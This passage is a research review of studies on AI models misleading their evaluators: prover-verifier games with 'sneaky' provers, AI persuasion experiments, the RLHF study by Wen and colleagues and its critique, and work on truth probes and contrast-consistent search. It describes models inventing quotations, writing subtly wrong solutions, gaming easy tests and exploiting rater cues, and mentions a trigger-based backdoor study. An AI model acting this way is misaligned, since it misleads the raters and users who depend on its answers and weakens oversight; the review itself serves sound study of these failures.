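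Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions. A large model, the prover, solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The researchers instructed the prover to be helpful on some problems and "sneaky" on others. In both roles, it earned a high reward for solutions that the verifier scored as likely to be correct, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions and repeated the process.

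The prover's early sneaky solutions often had several obvious mistakes and sentences that led nowhere. Later ones tended to have a single flaw in otherwise sound work. When GPT-4 graded short portions of the solutions, the average grade rose over the rounds, but the lowest grade within a solution stayed very low.

In one late example, two people want to paint 1,150 square feet, and each gallon of paint covers 400. The solution adds the areas correctly, explains why the number of gallons must be rounded up, and splits the bill evenly. But it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, it has them buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. Another late solution contained a more obvious error, that November has 11 days.

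Human raters also did worse on the sneaky solutions from later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten raters had one minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired or learned from the earlier rounds. Their accuracy was fairly high throughout. The study is weak evidence about people, although its result matches the verifier's.

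The main study was larger and didn't include the sneaky solutions. It collected 15,983 judgements from 75 raters, who had 45 seconds for each solution and couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four raters who did no better than chance. One of the provers was rewarded in training only for getting the right final answer, not for convincing anyone. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and were largely unintelligible late in training. Raters judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

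So outputs can become hard to judge even without a reward for approval. Few people would write solutions like those from the end of this training, so experience with human work gives a rater little help in judging them. Raters could judge the helpful prover's final solutions about as well as those from before training. That prover also solved more problems than the original model, though fewer than the prover trained only for correctness.

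Much of this could still be an old weakness, since raters can become less reliable just by seeing more of the errors they already tended to miss. If a pupil had written that 1,150/400 is 3.25, a rater with 45 seconds and no paper could easily have missed it. But pupils who make that mistake often make others nearby, and the rater needs to notice only one of them. The sneaky prover wrote more of the rare wrong solutions that have just one flaw. In the invented example, this is the rise in $b$ from 30% to 70%.

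Kirchner and colleagues warn that the verifier, like a rater, can be misled by cues. Helpful solutions were mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier could score well by recognizing the kind of solution. This was easy in the first round, where a very small classifier told the two kinds apart with an AUROC close to 1. A verifier that learned the difference in style would fail on a wrong solution written in the helpful style.

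### More claims than anyone can check

The largest study compares AI directly with people, but it concerns persuasion, not the rating of answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

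| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

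The researchers think that the volume of information explains much of AI's lead in persuasiveness. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching.

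Accuracy mattered less than the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also seemed largely unable to detect inaccuracy, since the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated with the impression that the partner had lied or made things up ($r = 0.05$).

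A long list of specifics suggests that a person knows something about the subject, because they had to recall and type every claim. A model can produce the same list in a second, and the list may contain errors. Such detail can mislead raters as well as people in conversation, though raters should be more careful because their job is to check the answer.

Even so, these results are the best evidence for the older-weakness explanation. People who made more claims were more persuasive, and when the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders did not differ by a statistically significant amount. AI seems to exploit a general weakness more fully than people can. But the number of claims may not be the whole cause. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

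A change of opinion on these policy questions isn't a false positive, because they have no gold label. AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would matter less for RLHF, where the developer records the rater's verdict immediately.

### More time, tools and critiques

Giving raters more time may not solve the problem. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97, but the extra time may not be why they caught it. When the ten programmers who talked through their reasoning called an assertion incorrect, they usually worked through a counterexample, most often to confirm a suspicion they already had. Someone who suspects nothing has no reason to spend the extra time.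 McAleese and colleagues' contractors took about 50 minutes and still missed many inserted bugs.

Tools help if the rater uses them on the right case. Running the incorrect assertion on [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] exposes the error immediately, and a calculator would have caught the mistake about the paint. Running the assertion on lists without repeated values would not expose the error, just as short queues did not expose the problem in the ticket program.

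Explanations are less reliable. Kaufman and colleagues found that comments describing an assertion didn't improve programmers' accuracy, even when exact. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made programmers less accurate than exact comments did. These incomplete comments also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment.

A critique points to possible faults. In a 2024 study, contractors who worked with CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. However, McAleese and colleagues note that critic models may also introduce consistent biases.

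Studies of working developers have been less encouraging. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professionals reviewed programs with or without an automatic review to start from. Those who had one found more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. They tended to focus on the code the automatic review had flagged and searched less elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close.

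Whether a critic finds a bug also depends on the type of bug. In small tests for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a search loop that stops at the wrong point, in every run. When the code broke a convention of its field that couldn't be inferred from the code itself, such as how insurers divide a premium over a year, detection rates for various models ranged from 0% to 100%.

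The test that comes closest to new-output errors had a negative result. McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions from a model to difficult programming-contest problems and paired one that passed a full set of tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. They were less accurate on harder problems, and model-written critiques of both solutions didn't help significantly. But contractors might have struggled just as much with failed solutions by human contestants, which the experiment didn't include. The critic was also an early model that wrote only one critique of each solution, so a stronger critic might do better.

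A better critic could still be biased towards code like its own. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that models tended to overrate the correctness of model-written code and underrate that of human code. This may be because human code looks less natural to them, in which case they too are relying on a cue that doesn't track correctness.

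## An experiment on whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, and the dispute over it

In the invented example above, training raised the share of wrong answers that look right from 30% to 70%. Wen and colleagues measured that share with real people, before and after RLHF, and found that it rose by 18 to 24 percentage points on reading questions and programming problems. Three other researchers later examined the training code and found that the model received only the opening of most passages it had to answer questions about, and that the reward model received no passages. The result and the objection are both fairly sound, because they concern different claims.

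### Misleading people by accident

Earlier researchers had deliberately made models mislead people. Wen and colleagues call this *I-Sophistry*, for "intended", and cite one team that fine-tuned a model to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and another that told a model to deceive its readers. They use *U-Sophistry*, for "unintended", to mean misleading behaviour that emerges even though the developers used innocuous rewards, training data and prompts.

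A sceptic can dismiss the intended kind, since a model trained to deceive will presumably deceive. The paper's importance therefore depends on its claim to have used "a standard RLHF pipeline", the claim that was later disputed.

Wen and colleagues also looked for something beyond ordinary reward hacking. As an example of the ordinary kind, they mention a summarizer that earned a high automatic score with barely readable summaries, which any person would have rejected. Misleading people is harder, because the policy is trained only on $R^{\text{train}}$ and what it learns has to work on raters who played no part in the training.

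### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, three to five people had settled the correct answer without a time limit. Wen and colleagues kept only that answer and the wrong option with the most votes, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems, and the model had to write a Python program to solve each one.

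Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate correct programs for 2,148 problems. They then ran reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For questions, a *task-specific* reward model, trained on 8,525 human verdicts on answers and their arguments. The people who gave these verdicts had no time limit.
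- Also for questions, a *general* reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers.
- For programs, the two-test rule described earlier. The simplest tests were those that the most attempts by the starting model passed.

The rule for programs, whether they pass two easy tests, doesn't come from ratings, so it needed a check against real raters. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two raters' verdicts. The full test suite, which measures whether a program is correct, correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

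### The raters and their instructions

The reading task had 35 raters, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The researchers had hired 45, but before the main study they dropped those who did very badly on ten practice items, particularly people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students, after removing some who submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's and some who wrote careless tests.

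Raters had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes for each program, during which they could write and run tests. They gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance. On the reading task, raters earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

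Each task used 250 questions. For the false positive rate, Wen and colleagues counted only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. This rules out one alternative explanation, that the trained model's remaining errors were on harder questions.

### What changed after training

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Rater error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
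|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. But the false positive rates rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract writes the first and last of these as "24.1%" and "18.3%", which a reader could mistake for the relative increases, which are about 59% and 62%.

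On the reading questions, raters accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers as correct after the model was trained with RLHF, whereas they would have accepted half by guessing at random. When the training used the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

For the general reward model, the published changes are enough to work out where the extra approval went. Let $W$ be the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, and $N$ the share that are right and rejected. The error rate is $W+N$, and approval is correctness $-\,N+W$. Solving for $W$ gives

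$$W=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{error rate}+\text{approval}-\text{correctness}),$$

so $W$ changed by $\tfrac{1}{2}(7.4+9.4+1.8)=9.3$ points. The share of answers that were right and accepted rose by only 0.1. Practically all of the additional approval went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, errors rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0. Since correctness barely changed, raters must also have rejected more right answers than before.

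The error rate rose for most raters, not just a few unusually persuadable people. It rose for 71% of raters in the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, 76% in the one with the general reward model, and 90% in the programming experiment. The probability of an average rise this large by chance was 0.003 in both reading experiments. The programming result was weaker, with a probability of 0.049 and only ten raters.

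Raters didn't put in less effort after RLHF either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, more of them accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. Wen and colleagues advise caution with these figures because the payments for the programming task discouraged raters from choosing "unsure".

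### How the outputs misled people

The starting model already invented evidence, but that evidence was often irrelevant or supported the other answer. The trained model was better at inventing evidence that supported its answer. On a question about what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do, it chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money, and supported it with an invented quotation full of figures for how much open access would add to national economies. A rater agreed with the answer, citing the statistics.

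Some of the evidence was real but selective. One question was whether the Belphins in a science-fiction story are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but both versions of the model chose aliens and quoted the story in support. The rater who saw the starting model's answer noticed that the quoted lines didn't rule out robots, while the one who saw the trained model's answer thought it provided the evidence needed. Checking the quotations against the story would not have helped, because the lines were in it.

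The trained model also argued more consistently for its conclusion. The starting model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which raters caught easily. The faults that remained after training tended to be subtle errors about cause and effect.

On the ticket problem, the starting model's program looked up the bills of the two previous customers even when there were none, and a rater spotted the faulty line. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line. It passed all five tests the rater wrote, and the rater accepted it.

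In other cases, the trained model's program was further from correct than the starting model's. In one pair, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the full test suite, but its structure was clear enough for a rater to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The rater couldn't follow its control flow, so they wrote three tests instead and accepted the program when it passed them. Across the sample, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more branching after training.

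These cases closely fit the cue mechanism, because the trained model stopped making the beginners' mistakes that raters look for but still made deeper ones. They also fit the reward, since a policy rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests, and raters write easy tests. Wen and colleagues found that this carried over to tests the policy had never seen, which people wrote under time pressure.

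### Training on the truth instead

If the flawed reward causes the model's answers to mislead people, a correct reward should mostly prevent this. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated the training with $R^*$, which gave a reward only for the right answer or for passing every test, and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. More answers were correct, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than under $R^{\text{train}}$.

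This control is more convincing for programs than for reading. A program is the whole output, so a reward for correct programs covers everything that a rater sees, and raters did become more confident and better calibrated. On the reading task, $R^*$ rewarded only the choice of answer, not the argument for it. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure", which counts as rejection. The low number of false positives on this task may only reflect that training with $R^*$ did not reward good arguments, honest or otherwise.

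### A policy that could not read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), set out to extend the experiment to feedback from AI models. They reran the original code with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while correctness fell slightly. They then found that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. The published starting model already chose "B" for 88.5% of questions, which Wen and colleagues hadn't known.

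The cause was in the code, which cut the input to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. Llama 2 can take 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened ones still had enough information to answer the questions. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% did not. These figures rest on one model's judgement, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full text.

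The shortened passages left little room for training to improve accuracy, whatever the reward, unless the answer options themselves give clues. By a rough calculation, a policy that answered perfectly whenever the passage was sufficient, which is 12 to 14% of the time, and guessed between two options otherwise would score about 56 or 57%. The actual policy started at about 52%.

The reward model was worse off than the policy, because the code gave it the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. It could distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and right answers from wrong ones, only by how the argument sounded. Since the policy couldn't find the right answer either, it had almost no way to increase its reward except by writing more plausible arguments.

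Chandna and colleagues are slightly too harsh when they complain that the paper never mentions these restrictions. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the code gave the policy a fragment of it, so few readers could have worked out from the table what each model actually received.

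The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The code cut each problem description at 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30 to 35% of them, and capped the model's programs at the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the cap may have pushed the policy towards dense code, which would be another reason raters found the programs hard to read, but they didn't test this. The control run with $R^*$ probably used the same limits. If so, the limits can't explain why raters did so much better with its programs, which is some evidence against the cap being the main cause.

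### The rerun with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then trained a policy against the general reward model with the restrictions removed, giving both models the whole story. Reward and accuracy now rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72% (36% to 70% in their training curves), whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Besides changing the story, the researchers switched from Llama 2, which couldn't take the longest inputs, to Llama-3.1-8B. They had the policy reason before it answered instead of justifying its answer afterwards. They also rewrote the instructions, and in the new version an automatic check marked each quotation as verified or unverified before it reached the reward model. The check alone would greatly reduce the reward for invented quotations, which were among the original model's most effective tricks.

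In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the new instructions but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story was responsible for most of the gain. But they report that the original pattern, with reward rising and correctness falling, didn't come back even though the text was missing again. Either the new model or the new instructions must have removed it, which fits poorly with their claim that the pattern was "entirely due" to the missing text.

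Their test for reward hacking was also stricter than the question requires, because they looked for a fall in correctness. Wen and colleagues' claim requires only that approval rises while correctness does not change, and in their original experiment correctness fell by less than two points. If a policy's correctness stays near chance while its reward keeps rising, the policy must be improving at something, which could be persuasion.

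Nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired policy's wrong answers, because measuring that takes human raters and Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. A pessimistic assumption is that this false positive rate would rise from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. Before training, 51% of answers are wrong, so about 24% of all answers are wrong and accepted. After training, 28% are wrong, so that share would fall to about 20%. The developer would be better off overall, but anyone who saw a wrong answer would be much more likely to believe it.

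Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings. They didn't repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward model, but they see no reason it would avoid the problem, since that reward model also lacked the story. For programs, they measured the accuracy of the published starting model and counted the shortened prompts, but did no new reinforcement learning. They attribute these gaps to a tight academic budget, since each run on full stories took eight large GPUs about three days.

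### Bug or design?

Wen and colleagues answered these points in the first version of the critique, which appeared in December 2025. They said the reward model lacked the article by design, to stand in for real raters who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. They also cited earlier research on supervising models, in which the human judges couldn't read the whole text either.

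This argument has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so a rater with three minutes reads perhaps a fifth of it. But that rater can still search the passage for a quotation and find that it isn't there. Chandna and colleagues also reply that the judges in the earlier research that supplied the human verdicts had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, a second debater arguing the other side. A reward model with none of this has much less information than the people it imitates.

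The reply is weaker about the policy. Raters' lack of time might justify hiding the story from the reward model, but it gives no reason to hide it from the policy, which has to answer the question. Wen and colleagues said that popular reinforcement learning software commonly cuts inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may well do the same. Perhaps some do, but it would be a strange choice for a reading task, and a developer who noticed that the policy always answered "B" would presumably look for the cause.

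They also denied that their result was a case of intended sophistry. They argued that nobody had prompted or fine-tuned the model to deceive, or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving, and that a reward that can be exploited isn't an instruction to exploit it. Chandna and colleagues think that much of the behaviour is an artefact of an unrealistic set-up and therefore closer to intended sophistry.

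The labels "unintended" and "standard" mix up whether anyone aimed at deception with whether the training resembled what developers ordinarily do. On the evidence, nobody aimed at deception, so "unintended" is a fair word for the result. But "standard" isn't, because the training for the reading task mostly didn't resemble ordinary practice.

### Existence and frequency

The flaws in the training code do not invalidate the human study. Raters could read the passage or run the program. They judged outputs from before and after training on the same questions, without knowing which was which, and accepted many more wrong outputs from after training. People found the later outputs more convincing, however they were produced. So optimizing a model against an imitation of raters can produce errors that real raters miss more often, even when no one is trying to mislead them. This holds for programs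 as well as arguments, and the objections to the programming experiment are milder. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if shortened inputs explained most of the effect in that experiment.

The experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. In the reading task, the policy could almost never find the right answer, and the reward model could never identify it. The rerun suggests that if a developer gives both models the information they need, the policy will learn to earn reward by answering correctly. The size of the increases, about 24 points, shouldn't be assumed to apply to commercial systems.

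A problem that is too hard can put a policy in the same position as missing text does. If the policy can't solve the problem and the rater can't check the answer, the policy can still get more reward by sounding right, even when it can see the whole problem. The reading experiment can therefore be seen as a crude simulation of tasks beyond the ability of both the policy and the rater. It is crude because real training mixes such problems with many that the policy can solve, and nobody has measured how much persuasive skill a policy would learn from that mixture.

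Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. They distinguish user feedback from feedback by paid raters. A user usually wants to be pleased or helped, whereas a rater can be told to check the answers.

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study. The nearest later result is in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which measures misleading language rather than wrong answers that people accept. It compares a model before and after RLHF, counting empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with technically true statements). After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent on its main test, a set of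 marketplace conversations. The effect is in the same direction as the one Wen and colleagues found, but an answer can contain weasel words and still be correct, so the result doesn't give a second estimate of the false positive rate.

### Are these new-output errors?

The experiment comes closer than most to isolating errors that arise from training, because the same pool of raters judged wrong answers to the same questions and only the way the model was wrong had changed. But it included no wrong answers written by people, who also invent quotations, so it doesn't show whether raters would have done just as badly with answers from a skilled human advocate.

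The trained policy's arguments were new, so no earlier text contains a verdict on the quotations it invented during training. But the questions had already been published with their correct answers, in QuALITY (2022) and APPS (2021). A later model's activations might therefore flag the policy's wrong answers only because the model has memorized the right ones.

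## Misconceptions already in the training text and what models represent about them

The training text usually contains corrections of popular misconceptions, which a model could recall. But the model has also learned to repeat the misconceptions, and a probe intended to detect the truth may instead detect what most people believe.

### Why predicting text teaches falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives two reasons why a language model may answer falsely. The model may have learned too little from its training text, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 for 1,241 × 123 (the answer is 152,643). Or it may have learned the text well, but the text is wrong. The paper calls the second kind of false answer an *imitative falsehood*, meaning one that is likely under the distribution of the training text.

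The training loss favours such answers. Suppose that 80% of the documents that mention breaking a mirror promise seven years of bad luck, and the other 20% deny it. A model that gives the superstition probability $q$ has an average loss of

$$-0.8\ln q-0.2\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.8$, where it is about 0.50. A model that gave the superstition only a 10% chance would be closer to the truth, but its loss would be 1.86, and training would push it back towards 80%.

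A model can do better than predicting 80% everywhere, because it can also use the rest of the document. A book of folklore will probably repeat the superstition and an encyclopedia will probably debunk it, so a model that distinguishes what is true from what a given writer thinks can predict both. Some critics, including Shanahan, argue that a system that only models the order of words can't be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that tracking the truth may be useful for predicting words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise argues that a system can track truth as a means to some other goal.

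### TruthfulQA, then and now

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. They tried a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped the questions it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it is only "I have no comment", so they separately recorded whether each answer was informative.

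With its best prompt, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. GPT-3 gave answers that were both false and informative 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the person.

Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. To test whether odd phrasing caused the larger models' errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia questions of the same form. Larger models did better on these, and rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. Both results suggest that the larger models had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

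That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerned models from 2019 to 2021, most of them trained only to predict text. Even then, Lin and colleagues thought that further training would help more than size. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on correct labels judged 92% of TruthfulQA's candidate answers correctly. This isn't directly comparable with GPT-3's 58%, because judging a given answer is easier than writing one. There doesn't seem to be a published score for the leading models of 2026, and one would be hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been public for five years and recent training text probably includes them.

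### What else the text contains

When the text repeats a misconception, a model's chance of representing the truth depends on what else is there.

The training text may also contain the correction. This is true of most TruthfulQA questions, because each has a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page. A model can build a representation of the truth by recalling the correction and by learning which kinds of document tend to be right. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) discusses earlier research linking truthfulness to writing style, such as the formal tone of an encyclopedia. It finds that models with enough training also acquire, more slowly, a truth signal that doesn't depend on vocabulary.

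Or the training text may contain evidence for the correction without stating it. Imagine that every local history says a certain engineer cut the ribbon at the opening of a bridge in 1874, while a parish register in the same corpus records his burial in 1869, and nobody has compared the two. A model could represent the truth only by combining them, and training does little to directly encourage this, because every document about the bridge repeats the legend. The model would have to learn to do this elsewhere, such as from the many other texts that use a person's date of death to rule out a claim. Even then, it might not make the connection when it reads a sentence about the bridge.

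The training text may also contain neither a correction of a misconception nor direct evidence against it. For example, every guidebook might say that a sealed tomb holds a certain king, though nobody has opened it or recorded who was buried there. A model can then use only a general pattern, such as how often legends of this sort turn out to be true. That might justify some doubt about all such legends, but it can't show which ones are false.

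Most experiments on truth and popular belief use misconceptions that were already in the training text. An experimenter who tests a probe only on these can't tell recall from inference.

### Telling truth from popularity

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that people can label only statements whose truth is already settled. For such statements, being true nearly coincides with being commonly believed and with appearing in textbooks, so a probe trained on the labels would score well by tracking any of the three. If the labels include a popular mistake, a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth. One dataset they examined included the statement that humans have five senses, which they consider "not unambiguously true".

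They also found that probes had learned the wrong property. Probes they trained on LLaMA 30B's activations, using Azaria and Mitchell's method, classified scientific statements with 81 to 83% accuracy. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised that accuracy only to between 53 and 60%.

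Later probes were more accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes one by Bürger and colleagues that classified unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy in Llama-3-8B. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's truth probes with a classifier given only the wording. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the wording-only classifier was 49% accurate, so the probes were detecting more than wording. But they didn't always transfer. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements was 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model, and 55% accurate in a 70-billion-parameter one.

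These statements can't separate truth from popularity, because few people hold false beliefs about which of two numbers is larger. For that, an experimenter needs all four cells of a table like this one:

| | Commonly believed | Not commonly believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | Tripoli is a city in Libya | Coughing can't effectively stop a heart attack |
| False | Breaking a mirror brings bad luck | Rome is the name of a country |

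Most truth datasets contain statements like the ones about Tripoli and Rome. A probe that tracks popularity would get all of those right and the other two wrong. TruthfulQA mostly contains statements like the other two, so a probe trained on it could instead respond to any sentence that contradicts a popular belief. A probe that works on both kinds of data is more likely to track truth.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence of this sort in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They paired TruthfulQA's questions with true and false answers and ran the 5,918 pairs through LLaMA-7B. They fitted a separate linear probe for each attention head, a component that moves information between token positions. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. Li and colleagues report that this was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers, although part of the gap must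 arise because judging an answer is easier than writing one.

They then used the probes to steer the model. They chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, for each one, found the direction from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. As the model wrote each token, they pushed the heads' outputs in these directions by 15 standard deviations. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The push has to be moderate, because a stronger one makes the model say "I have no comment" more often.

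The directions could represent truth or merely opposition to popular beliefs, and the TruthfulQA score can't distinguish between the two. Li and colleagues also applied the directions, unchanged, to ordinary factual questions. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge). If the directions only opposed popular beliefs, steering with them should have made the model worse at questions where the popular answer is right. The gains are small, but they are some evidence that the directions are related to truth.

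### Searching without labels

If human labels may contain human mistakes, an obvious idea is to do without them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe outputs $p^+$ for the statement and $p^-$ for the negation, the loss is

$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement.

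A probe for popular belief can pass this test too. For "breaking a mirror brings bad luck" and its negation, a probe for truth might output 0.01 and 0.99, and a probe for popular belief 0.99 and 0.01. Both probes would have a loss of 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann argue more generally that consistency alone can't single out truth. When they tried CCS on simple sentences, the probes reached a low loss but were only 50 to 57% accurate. Most had learned which sentence of each pair contained a negation.

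Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe predicts it with the lowest possible loss. To test which property the search finds in practice, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Each prompt also included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion well but failed to predict whether the review was positive.

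The activations still contained the right answer. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted them, the reviews separated first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by the sentiment of the review. Probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments. The unsupervised methods failed because nothing in them specified which of the two properties the researchers wanted. The researchers caution that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, rather than her opinion itself.

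In a subtler version, Alice gave correct answers in the examples except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answers about companies. The other two unsupervised methods mostly still predicted the correct topic.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of many political groups and cultures helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) cites work in which linear probes accurately decoded beliefs from two perspectives.

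### Characters with false beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared falsehoods that people used to believe, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with falsehoods on the same topics that people of the time would have rejected. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and measured truth with a probe scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

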